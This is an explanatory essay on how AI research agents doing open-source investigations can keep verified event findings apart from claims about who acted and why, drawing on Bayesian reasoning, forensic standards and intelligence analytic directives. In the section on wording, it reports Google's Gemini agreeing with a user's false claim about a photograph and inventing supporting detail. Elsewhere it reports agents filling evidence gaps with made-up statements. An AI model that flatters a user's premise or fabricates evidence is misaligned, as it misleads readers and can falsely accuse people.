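# Training AI Investigators to Separate Verified Findings from Attribution and Intent Claims

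## What an investigation claims about events, actors and intentions

An open-source investigation uses publicly or commercially available material, such as social media posts, photographs, company records and satellite pictures. Practitioners usually call this work "open-source intelligence", or OSINT. Human rights lawyers use it to document attacks in places they cannot enter, journalists use it to check footage, and security companies use it to study hackers. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a handbook from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, defines open material as anything a member of the public can see, buy or formally request without special legal status or unauthorized access. This technically includes leaked files that someone has posted online, but not replies that an investigator elicits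 from a stranger in a chat room.

The handbook divides an investigation into six phases: searching, a first judgment of whether an item is worth keeping, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators repeat this cycle many times before reporting, since each discovery suggests new searches. Much of the early work dealt with physical events such as air strikes. Di Salvo (2026), in *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, describes how investigators have lately used the same methods on disinformation, asking who runs a network of fake news sites and who earns money from it. These questions need a different kind of answer, because a place and a time may be enough to establish where a missile fell but not who owns a website.

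AI models can now carry out a good part of this cycle on their own. A research agent is a model that searches, reads sources and writes a cited report over many steps. Companies often sell the service as "deep research". *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's work to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. The agent typically breaks a question into smaller ones and sends a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts. It fetches some of the pages in full, adds them to a pool of evidence, and decides whether to search again. When it stops, it writes the report from the question and the pool. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the same loop as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research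 system* describes a version in which one agent plans and several others search in parallel.

The writing step deserves the most suspicion because nothing in the loop itself stops a model from making a claim stronger than the pages in its pool support. Yu and colleagues describe one such failure, "synthesis hallucination", in which the model runs out of evidence before it completes the outline and fills the gaps with what it learned in training. They write that this commonly happens when a report has to meet complex structural requirements. An investigative template with separate headings for the culprit and the motive seems likely to encourage it. They also describe agents that overlook conflicts between sources and rely on whichever source they found first.

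### The forty websites

In an invented example, forty websites publish the same forged document about a candidate within an hour. A research agent investigates and writes, "Company A ran the forty websites that published the forged document, and did so to sway the election." This sentence contains claims at three levels, although it reads as one finding. The claims concern an event (what happened), an actor (who did it), and an intent (why, and whether on purpose).

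For the event, the agent has to show that forty sites carried the document, that the copies match, that they all appeared within the hour, and that the document is a forgery. Good captures of the pages establish most of this. For court use, OHCHR asks for at least the page's address, its source code and an image of the full page. Investigators can add a hash value, a short string computed from a file, to show whether two copies are identical. Timing is a little harder to prove because a site's owner can display any date. A copy in an outside archive is better evidence, because it shows that the page had appeared by the time it was archived. To show that the document is forged, investigators need the genuine record or a detail in the document that could not have existed on its supposed date. The forty copies are good evidence that forty sites carried the document, but they count as only one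 source on whether its contents are true, because they have one origin.

That material makes the event claim a verified finding, because identified sources support it directly and another person could check it by following the same steps. None of the material concerns company A.

The verb "ran" is ambiguous. It could mean that the company registered the domains, paid for the servers, held the passwords or told somebody else what to post, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A hosting firm, for example, pays for servers on behalf of customers it has never met. Investigators look for a set of traces that one operator would leave and others would not. In a case that Di Salvo recounts, the investigative group Bellingcat and three news organisations set out to identify who administered a large site for deepfake pornography. They assembled a decade-long trail from throwaway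 email addresses, recurring usernames, a distinctive password and IP addresses, and found supporting evidence in analytics tags and software that related domains shared. A single shared tag would have been weak evidence, since anyone can copy one. The conclusion of such work is an attribution, a judgment that a named person, group or state is responsible, and it remains a judgment even when the evidence is very good.

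Suppose company A did run the sites. Its staff may have wanted to move votes. They may also have wanted advertising money, which is plausible because Di Salvo cites an investigation by ProPublica that found Google's advertising network placing major brands' advertisements on disinformation sites. A client may have paid for the posts without giving a reason. Or an automatic feed may have copied the document to all forty sites without anyone at the company knowing it was a forgery. To choose among these explanations, an investigator would want instructions, contracts, messages between staff, or a pattern of targeting that makes sense for only one purpose. Knowledge and purpose also need separate evidence, since a person can know that a document is false and post it purely for the traffic. A later swing in the polls would be weak evidence of either.

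An overclaim is a statement that is stronger, or at a higher level, than the evidence supports. The agent's sentence may overclaim in two ways even if everything it says about the websites is right, and each claim it adds can only lower the chance that the whole sentence is true. A company or person wrongly named by an agent can lose customers, work or safety before a correction appears, and some people have gone to court after AI systems falsely accused them. A government that accepts the wrong name may retaliate against a bystander while the real operator carries on.

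### Support, likelihood and open questions

A claim can have the full support of its source and still be false. Suppose the agent cites a newspaper article whose reporter wrote that company A owned the websites. The citation is sound. If the reporter confused two companies with similar names, the claim is wrong all the same. The reverse happens too: as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out, an answer can be correct while its citations fail to support it. So a reader who checks only the citations will miss the reporter's mistake, and a reader who checks only the outcome will miss a lucky guess. (Researchers who study citations use "attribution" for the link between a sentence and its source. In what follows the word always means a judgment about responsibility.)

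Likelihood and analytic confidence are also easy to confuse. Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks a statement is, and intelligence agencies have official scales for expressing it. Analytic confidence is how solid the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. Two analysts might both put the chance that company A ran the sites at 60%, one using payment and server records that leave only company A and a former contractor with the same access as candidates, and the other using an anonymous tip. A single new document could change the second analyst's estimate to 10% or 95%, while the first analyst has already seen most of the available evidence. A reader given only the 60% figure cannot tell how strong the evidence behind it is.

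Declining to make a claim because the evidence does not settle it is called abstention, and it differs from denying the claim. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video that appeared to show an Israeli strike on a street in northern Tehran. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, by three staff members of the human rights organisation WITNESS, reports that fact-checkers matched the buildings and declared the video genuine, while specialists in AI detection saw local blurring and an odd blast effect that might point to manipulation. Nobody disputed the strike itself. It is therefore accurate to say "we do not know whether the video is authentic", but "the video is fake" is a new claim that needs its own evidence. Likewise, "the evidence does not show who ran the forty websites" does not mean "company A did not run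 them".

Models can blur this difference simply because the question doesn't allow an answer that expresses it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested AI judges on claims about invented people, so that the attached news reports were the main evidence available. Some claims came with several identical reports and a note that all were reprints of one wire story. When Google's Gemini Pro could answer only True or False, it answered False to 90% of 80 false claims with three reprints, and to all of them with ten. But the judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so Gemini Pro was denying claims without information about whether they were true. When it could also answer Unsure, it did so for every claim that carried the note. The test used short factual claims rather than investigations, but the result suggests that a report form should let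 an agent leave the culprit's name blank.

### Checking stated probabilities

An agent is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can be judged only over many accusations, but the Brier score can be calculated for each claim. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better.

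Suppose an agent names a culprit in ten cases and is right in six. If it states 90% confidence every time, its penalty is 0.01 for each correct name and 0.81 for each wrong one, for an average of 0.33. If it states 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, and the average is 0.24. An agent that always answers 50% without investigating averages 0.25, so it scores better than the agent that states 90%, even though that agent is right in most cases.

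Both measures need cases in which somebody eventually learns the truth. This is common enough for events but rarer for culprits, and there may never be a settled answer about motives to score against.

### How wording raises a claim

An agent can turn a claim about an event into a claim about intent without finding new evidence. "Forty websites published the document" describes an event, and it names websites because nobody yet knows who posted the document. "Planted" adds a claim about intent, that somebody placed the document so that others would find it and believe it. "Conspired to plant" adds an agreement between at least two parties. All three versions could rest on the same captures and timestamps.

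Smaller words can also add claims about actors or intent. Forty posts in one hour are simultaneous, but calling them "coordinated" means that somebody arranged them, and an automatic feed might explain the timing just as well. A sentence about timing, such as "company A's websites posted the document at nine", can contain an accusation in its possessive, here that the websites belong to company A. "Forged" goes slightly beyond the finding that the document is not what it purports to be, because it implies that someone meant to deceive. It does not imply that the forger and the publisher are the same.

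Some of this drift happens between source and summary. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses a five-level scale to rate how faithfully an answer reflects the page it cites, because a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" misses partial distortions, such as repeating a claim without its crucial qualifier. If a registry entry lists an address that company A once used, and the agent writes that company A registered the domains, a quick check of the citation may well miss the error.

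A user's question can also contain an accusation. In a WITNESS test described at the Reuters Institute, Google's Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when asked neutrally. When the testers said they had read that the picture came from the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and invented supporting detail. A user who asks "Why did company A plant the document?" assumes the event, the actor and the intention, and an agent that behaves as Gemini did will accept all three and look for a motive.

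OHCHR advises human investigators to record their assumptions as assumptions before they start searching. In the report, they should use neutral language, keep their own judgments separate from the underlying data, and state any gaps in the information.

### What researchers have tested so far

There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems can keep to such rules. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, July 2026) surveyed 74 studies, of which 14 dealt mainly with collection, 12 with analysis, 6 with verification, 5 with reporting and 4 with human review. It found no study of an agentic system that had tested whether human oversight caught errors.

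These counts are rough. The team chose the studies by expert judgment, one person screened and coded them, and 14 of the 74 were unrelated to OSINT. Verification is also tied with data processing, so a few more papers could change the ranking of the smaller stages. The survey's finding on hallucination, meaning fabricated or unsupported statements, seems more reliable. More than twenty of the studies name it as a concern, but only one of the 48 that Palmieri and colleagues examined in full detail measured it end to end, in the finished output of an OSINT system working on OSINT data.

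That one measurement is a hallucination rate of 4%, from a bachelor's thesis at an Italian university. The student connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to a private and carefully curated collection of documents. The system failed to complete 11% of its tasks, and nobody outside can repeat the test. Palmieri and colleagues treat 4% as a minimum, measured under favourable conditions, which seems right. Even at face value, the figure is of limited use to anyone worried about company A, because it counts a wrong date and a false accusation each as one hallucination. An overall rate of 4% could therefore include very few false accusations or a great many. To judge how well AI investigators separate events, actors and intentions, readers have to rely mostly on related work, such as tests of citations, of cyber-threat reports and of human analysts, and allow for the differences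 between those tasks and an actual investigation.

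## Why proof of an event is not proof of who did it or why

Captures of forty websites can prove that the sites published a forged document, but they would look the same whoever ran the sites, so they don't help an investigator choose between company A and another suspect. For that, the investigator needs evidence of a kind that one suspect would be more likely to leave than another, and a way to weigh it.

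The usual way to weigh evidence for a claim is Bayes' rule. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rule in the form that forensic scientists use. The investigator starts with the odds of the claim, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 favours the rival.

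The figures below for the forty websites are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a research agent, before looking at any traces, gives company A a 10% chance (odds of 1:9) of having run the sites, because it is one of several firms with the means to do so. The agent then finds that the sites share a hosting provider with company A's own website, and judges this three times as likely if company A ran them than if somebody else did. The odds become 3:9, or a 25% chance. The shared hosting is evidence against the company, but somebody else is still three times as likely to be responsible.

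The hosting may be three times likelier if company A did it, but that does not by itself make company A three times likelier to have done it than not. Confusing the two is an easy mistake, which statisticians call transposing the conditional. It is also called the prosecutor's fallacy, although Hicks and colleagues hear it just as often from defenders, judges and journalists. In one of their examples, the likelihood ratio is a million but the prior odds are 1 to 10 million, so the claim's probability is 9%. In another, a laboratory found a urine sample's DNA about a billion times likelier if it came from an athlete's sister than from an unrelated person. The scientist reported a 99.9999999% probability that the sister was the source, but the athlete's lawyer replied that the athlete had no sister.

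Next the agent finds comments in the websites' code written in a language that company A's staff speak. It expects such comments 80% of the time if company A built the sites and 20% of the time if somebody else did, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds rise to 12:9, a probability of 57%, so the agent can now say that company A probably ran the sites.

This step assumes that, for a given operator, the choice of hosting provider is independent of the language of the comments, which could easily be false. If the provider sells mainly to speakers of that language, rivals who use that provider might leave such comments half the time instead of a fifth. The ratio would then be only 1.6 and the result 35%. The assumption can also make the result too low, because two traces that are each common among rivals may rarely occur together. So the agent should estimate how probable each new trace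 is given the traces it already has.

### Planted traces

Anyone can type a comment in a foreign language, including an operator who wants company A to take the blame. Evidence planted to make someone else appear responsible is called a false flag, and hackers have used it in real operations. Suppose that other actors would plant this trace 30% of the time, and would otherwise leave it by accident 20% of the time, as before. The probability of seeing the trace is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44 if another actor ran the sites, compared with 0.8 if company A did. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.8, and the probability that company A ran the sites falls from 57% to 38%, even though the agent has found nothing new in the code.

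The 30% is a guess, and the result depends on it. If others would plant the trace 75% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the trace doesn't help show whether company A was responsible. Above 75%, the trace counts slightly in company A's favour, because others would be more likely to leave it than company A would.

The chance of planting also limits the ratio. Even if company A always left the trace and no rival ever left it by accident, a 30% chance of planting would cap the ratio at 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A more distinctive trace therefore doesn't help much if a rival can copy it. A bank's record of a payment may be less distinctive than a telltale phrase, but it is much harder to fake, so it is usually better evidence.

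An agent could abuse this reasoning to dismiss anything. The suggestion that someone planted a trace is itself a claim, and the agent should have grounds for it, such as a rival who knew company A's habits and stood to gain from its disgrace.

### Copied sources

Now suppose the agent has only the hosting evidence but finds it in three news articles. If it treats each article as independent evidence with a ratio of 3, it multiplies the odds by 27 and gets 27:9, or 75%. If two of the articles copied the first, the correct probability is still 25%.

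Three reporters each looking up the hosting records would not justify 75% either. Their reports would make it nearly certain that the sites share a provider with company A, but the likelihood ratio of that fact stays at 3 however many people confirm it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the general result that reports derived from one piece of evidence cannot together contain more information about the truth than the evidence itself.

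Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles, which is a low estimate because many of the matching copies were not in the sample. In the paper's tests of AI judges, Microsoft's small phi4 model accepted 21% of the false claims when given one report and 90% when given three identical reprints. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance, but it accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently. An agent will often encounter reworded copies, because newspapers rewrite wire stories and language models now do so cheaply. Software for finding near-duplicates caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by three language models.

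Bara considers two reports that agree, each right 70% of the time. Their claim has a 70% chance of being true if the second report is a copy of the first, and about an 84% chance if the two are independent. The reports may be word for word the same either way, so no method that examines only their text can always give the right answer. The agent has to find out where each report came from, for instance from agency credits, publication times and the documents a reporter cites. It should also check these details, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing authenticates the claim.

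Telling the agent to count each source once prevents double counting but can throw away real evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and told them how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation was 0.3, and only one if they always erred together.

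When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without advice. When told to count each source once, they did so in all 744 cases and became less accurate. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were unrelated, but more accurate when the reports were effectively copies. The best models can evidently do this arithmetic when they are given the correlation, but an investigator would normally have to estimate it.

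An agent system can also create duplicate evidence itself by sending several agents to read the same document. Bara had a small language model read invented company memos up to 32 times each and pooled its revenue estimates as if they were independent. Ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time did so 94% of the time with one reading and 26% of the time with 32 readings.

In Bara's formula, *m* reports whose errors have correlation *ρ* count as *m*/[1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)] independent ones. Errors in the memo itself produced a correlation of 0.33, so 32 readings counted as fewer than three independent ones. The model also tended to repeat its own misreadings, and including these lowers the figure to about 1.2. The formula is exact only for a simple statistical model of the errors, and the memos were much tidier than real case material. Still, if five agents all name company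 A after reading the same newspaper article, their agreement should add very little confidence.

### The probability of the whole accusation

The claim "Company A ran the forty websites that published the forged document, and did so to sway the election" is true only if the event, the actor and the intent are all as stated. Its probability is that of the event, times that of the actor given the event, times that of the intent given both. If these are 98%, 57% and 60%, the full claim has a probability of 34%, so it is about twice as likely to be false as true, even though each part is more likely true than not. If the probability for the actor is instead the 38% that allows for planted traces, the full claim falls to 22%.

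Multiplying the three figures works even if the claims aren't independent, as long as each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true. An agent can easily get this wrong when estimating intent. It might be 60% sure that *whoever* ran the sites wanted to sway the election, and multiply by that figure. But suppose company A is an advertising business and the other suspects are mostly campaign groups. The 60% could then be an average of 35% for company A and 93% for the others, and the probability of the full accusation would be 20% instead of 34%. If the agent has only the separate probabilities of 98%, 57% and 60%, and doesn't know how the claims are related, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from 15% to 57%.

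### What forensic scientists leave to the court

Forensic scientists have dealt with a similar chain for decades. In 1998 Cook, Evett and colleagues, associated with the Forensic Science Service of England and Wales, proposed a "hierarchy of propositions" with three main levels. In a burglary case, the source level concerns whether the blood on a broken window came from the defendant. The activity level concerns whether the defendant broke the window, and the offence level concerns whether the defendant committed the burglary.

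A likelihood ratio at one level does not carry over to the next. A DNA result might be a million times more likely if the blood is the defendant's than if it is a stranger's, but if the defendant is a glazier who cut a hand repairing that window, the same result may be useless for deciding who later broke it. Hicks and colleagues describe two men who admit they were in a stolen car when it hit a group of pedestrians, but each claims the other was driving. Finding their DNA in the car would not show who was driving, though finding out whose DNA was on the driver's airbag might help a good deal.

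For the websites, a source-level claim might be that a payment for the server came from company A's account. An activity-level claim might be that company A's staff posted the document, and an offence-level claim might be that the company unlawfully interfered in an election. These levels do not correspond exactly to events, actors and intentions, since the first two both bear on the actor. This is useful because it separates paying for the server from posting the document, which an agent might conflate when it writes that company A "ran" the sites.

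Scientists usually leave the offence level to the court. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, which covers software for interpreting DNA mixtures, gives the conventional reason that guilt is for the court to decide. Hicks and colleagues give another reason, which I expect matters more for investigators outside a courtroom.

Hicks and colleagues hold that scientists should never give the probability of a claim at any level, only the probability of their findings if the claim is true. Scientific expertise seldom adds anything at the offence level in particular, because an activity and an offence often differ only in intent or consent, and DNA gives no information about either. The University of Dundee's *4.9 Activity level propositions* gives the example of a court that accepts that the defendant kicked the claimant but still has to decide whether the kick was lawful. Hicks and colleagues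 allow exceptions, such as a burglary in which a scientist has to combine shoe marks, fibres and DNA from several activities.

Reporting only low-level findings can still mislead readers. *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities* warns that a court may mistake a finding about the source for a finding about the activity, and convict the wrong person. Similarly, if an agent reports only that a payment came from company A's account, readers may conclude that the company posted the document. The agent should add that a hosting reseller would make the same payment for a customer. This caveat matters more in a published investigation than in a trial, where a defence lawyer could raise it.

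### Why intent is hardest

The same act usually fits several motives. Suppose that publishing on forty sites within an hour is 90% likely if company A wanted to sway the election and 60% likely if it only wanted advertising money. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. A reader who began with even odds between the two motives ends at 60% for the political one, the figure in the chain above. A reader who thought company A was an ordinary advertising business, and began at 10%, ends at 14%. A reader who already distrusted the company, and began at 90%, ends at 93%. With the probability that company A was the actor at 57%, the full accusation is 8% likely for the trusting reader and 52% likely for the distrustful one. Both saw the same evidence, and most of the difference comes from what they thought of company A beforehand.

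Better evidence narrows the gap between the two readers. An authentic message in which a manager tells staff to publish the document before people vote might be 50 times as likely if the motive was political as if it was not. That message would move the reader at 14% to 89%, and the reader at 93% to more than 99%. The agent would still have to check that nobody forged the message and that the manager was not boasting to a client.

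A serious objection to this caution is that it protects wrongdoers. Careful offenders give orders by word of mouth, work through intermediaries and prepare an innocent explanation, so they will benefit most if investigators refuse to infer intent without a written order. Opinio Juris (2026), a blog on international law, made a version of this argument about genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a protected group. It described the International Court of Justice's standards of proof as "structurally designed" to make findings of genocide rare.

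Six months later, in November 2026, the International Court of Justice made such a finding. It held in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2016 and 2017. The vote was nine to six. Amos (2026) notes in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* that no international court had made this finding against a state before. Myanmar did not dispute that it had carried out operations. According to the UN's investigators for Myanmar, the IIMM (2026), it argued that they were a legitimate response to terrorism, while The Gambia argued that the pattern of attacks showed genocidal intent.

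In the judgment, the court examines the facts first, then whether they amount to acts that the Genocide Convention prohibits, and only then intent. On intent, it considers the background of discrimination and hate speech, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, sexual violence and attacks on children, and how systematic and extensive the conduct was. It then considers whether Myanmar's conduct could have another explanation. A court can therefore infer intent from a pattern of conduct under a very strict standard, but it has to decide intent separately from establishing what happened, and test rival explanations.

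Milanovic writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the court kept its requirement of "fully conclusive" evidence. It also treated the findings of a UN fact-finding mission with some caution, because the mission had needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" them. When a research agent cites such an inquiry, it should report the inquiry's standard of proof along with its conclusion.

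Lawyers still disagree about how to infer genocidal intent from evidence. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, explains that the judges agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but need not be the only intent, since a state may want both to expel a group and to destroy it. They disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Klamberg argues that courts need a method for testing whether an alternative explanation has support and whether it excludes genocidal intent. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, worry that the court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

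The objection therefore defeats a rule that investigators should never infer intent, but they can still be required to have separate evidence for it. They could find such evidence about company A's motive without a confession. If the forty sites had shown the forgery only to readers in marginal districts, and had switched off their advertising to do so, advertising revenue would be hard to defend as the motive. An agent could report that pattern, explain why it favours a political motive, and list the explanations that remain, such as a paying client whose reasons company A never asked about.

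## What intelligence standards require of a written judgment

An agent that estimates a 38% chance that company A ran the forty websites still has to report that estimate, and intelligence reports usually express such estimates in words, which people can interpret very differently. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates for many years, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An estimate from March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

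Kent divided the statements in intelligence reports into three kinds, using a briefing on aerial photographs as the example. The first kind is close to indisputable fact, such as the statement that there is a new airfield at a certain spot. The second is a judgment about something knowable, such as the statement that the airfield is military, which is about 90% certain given the aircraft parked there. The third is a judgment about something that may be unknowable, such as whether the airfield's owners will lengthen the runways, because they may not have decided yet. Who ran the forty websites is knowable in this sense, since somebody knows it, and the reason they did it is in most cases knowable too. Kent's scheme therefore separates facts from judgments but puts attribution and past intent in the same class.

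For the judgments, Kent proposed a chart of five phrases with odds attached, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). He reserved "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted analysts never to combine it with an adjective such as "serious". Some colleagues liked the chart but others laughed at it, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

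An official vocabulary came only after a much larger failure. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but searchers found none after the invasion. Cardillo (2010), then deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that this estimate shocked analysts more than the attacks of September 11, 2001 did. Congress responded to both failures with a 2004 law that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and ordered regular reviews of analysts' work. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) recounts that the law set out four standards for analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 raised the number to eight in 2007 and nine in 2015.

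ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the reissued directive, appears to still be in force. Later amendments cover annual training and the official who hears complaints about biased analysis, and do not change the nine standards. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list on a website the office no longer updates, includes no replacement but notes all the policies are under review. Five of the nine standards apply directly to accusations.

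### Describing the sources

Under Standard 1, analysts should identify their sources and describe what affects each source's quality, such as its age, access to the facts, motives and possible deception. The standard also encourages a short summary of which sources matter most to the main judgments. For company A, analysts would write in this summary that the case depends on hosting records and comments in the code, and that the newspaper articles add almost nothing.

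Military attachés and other reporting services have used a more compact notation, in which each report receives a letter and a number, such as A-2 or C-3. The letter grades the source's reliability from A (best) to E (worst), with F for a source that nobody can judge. The number grades the content, and Kent lists the meanings as 1 (confirmed by other sources), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful), 5 (probably false) and 6 (impossible to judge).

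Grading the source and the information separately is better than giving one grade because a good newspaper can print an implausible story and a known liar can tell the truth. The notation can also record that something cannot be judged, so an anonymous tip that nobody can check should get F-6, not F-5. An agent that mistakes reprints for independent confirmation would wrongly raise a newspaper's accusation from 2 to 1. The grade applies only to the report, not to conclusions an analyst draws from it.

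### Words for likelihood and confidence

Standard 2 requires analysts who express a likelihood to choose from two matching sets of seven terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also lists seven terms, in a "probability yardstick". According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence first developed the yardstick in the early 2000s.

| US range | US terms | UK range (approximate) | UK term |
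|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | above 0–5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 40% to below 50% | realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | likely; probable | 55–75% | likely or probable |
| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | 80–90% | highly likely |
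| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | 95% to below 100% | almost certain |

The US ranges share endpoints, so an analyst can call a 20% chance either "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The UK ranges have gaps, and the 38% for company A falls in one. The UK term "realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to forbid, although a reader can look up what it means.

The UK government prefers words because a figure such as 55% could make a judgment look more precise than it is. However, "likely" covers both 57% and 75%, and Friedman, Baker and colleagues found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that rounding numerical forecasts to verbal categories like this one made them less accurate.

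Standard 2 also covers analytic confidence. A report that gives a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have high confidence that company A probably ran the websites" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader will remember "high" and forget "probably". Two sentences avoid the problem: "Company A probably ran the websites. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have seen no payment records."

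The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The UK system goes further by basing the rating on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A statement alongside the rating explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Likelihood and confidence are partly linked. Thin evidence should rarely support a judgment of "almost certain", so an agent that reports near-certainty with low confidence has probably got one of them wrong.

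### Assumptions, alternatives and difficult calls

Standard 3 requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap, and explain what follows if it is wrong. The estimate for company A depends heavily on the assumption that there is a 30% chance a rival would plant the comments in the code.

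Standard 4 requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative explanations, and to name signs that would make each one more or less likely. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) add that analysts should be able to imagine evidence against their own hypothesis. This test is useful for claims about intent because hardly anything could contradict some of them, such as "company A wanted influence". A message between managers could contradict the more specific claim that company A knew before publication that the document was false.

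Under Standard 8, intelligence analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", so they cannot simply refuse to name anyone, as an agent might after so many warnings. Kent described how readers also pressed analysts for judgments. By convention, analysts could not write that something was impossible to estimate, because officials would ask what they were paid for or threaten to ask people who knew less. Kent's colleagues sometimes responded by labelling the whole document as assumptions for planning, which seems more honest than inventing an estimate.

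Standard 8 does not fully suit published investigations. An official who reads in a classified report that there is a 38% chance company A is responsible can order more work privately. If a research agent publishes the same estimate, customers may quickly leave the company. A sensible compromise would be to record the estimate in the working file, where an editor can question it, and to decide separately whether to publish the name. The directive has a related rule that analysts should include personal information only when it serves a specific analytic purpose.

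### Rewriting an accusation

Here is an invented paragraph that an agent might write about the forty websites:

> Company A ran the forty websites that planted a forged document about the candidate, as three news outlets have confirmed. The websites use the company's hosting provider, and their code contains comments in the language the company's staff speak. We have high confidence that the company very likely meant to sway the election.

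The version below meets the five standards and uses the invented probabilities from the previous section. It names the company because it is written for an editor or client.

> Page captures and copies in an outside archive show that forty websites published the same document within an hour. The document is almost certainly not genuine, because it contradicts the official record it claims to reproduce. We have not established who ran the websites. Company A is a suspect, but on present evidence it is unlikely (about 40%) to have run them. The websites share a hosting provider with the company's own site, and their code contains comments in a language its staff speak. Three news articles name the company, but two copied the first, which relied on the same hosting records. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have seen no payment or login records, which could change it greatly.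 The estimate assumes a 30% chance that another operator would have planted the comments to incriminate company A, and if we could rule that out, company A would be the likely operator. We found no direct evidence of motive. If company A did run the websites, it is likely (about 60%) that it wanted to sway the election, assuming that political and commercial motives were equally probable before we considered the timing of the posts. The main alternative motive is advertising income, and contracts or internal messages could show which motive is right.

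| Original wording | Change | What the change does | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "planted a forged document" | "published", and "almost certainly not genuine" | Takes the claim about purpose out of the account of the event, and gives the judgment about the document a likelihood | 2, 3 |
| "Company A ran" | "unlikely (about 40%) to have run them" | Turns an apparent fact into a judgment, but still gives an estimate | 2, 3, 8 |
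| "three news outlets have confirmed" | "two copied the first" | Shows that the articles add no independent evidence | 1 |
| No assumptions stated | The 30% chance of planting, and the equal starting odds for motive | Lets readers see what the estimates depend on | 3 |
| No rival explanations | Another operator; advertising income | Gives readers alternatives, and evidence that could decide between them | 4 |
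| "high confidence that the company very likely" | Confidence and likelihood in separate sentences | Stops readers from confusing the two | 2 |
| "meant to sway the election" | "If company A did run the websites" | Makes the claim about intent depend on the claim about the actor | None |

Kent noticed that readers who see only "improbable" may dismiss a 30% chance of something important, though it deserves attention. A number beside "unlikely" addresses this problem. Without the number, readers could take "company A is unlikely to have run the websites" as clearing the company, even though the evidence raised the probability that the company ran them from 10% to almost 40%.

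### Where the directive stops

No standard requires the last change in the table. The directive separates information from judgment, but who acted and why are both judgments, and an analyst may put them in one sentence under one likelihood. The sentence "We judge that company A likely ran the websites to sway the election" is worded as a judgment, uses an approved term and includes no confidence level. Yet on the earlier figures, the whole claim has a probability of only 22% to 34%, which is "unlikely" on the directive's scale.

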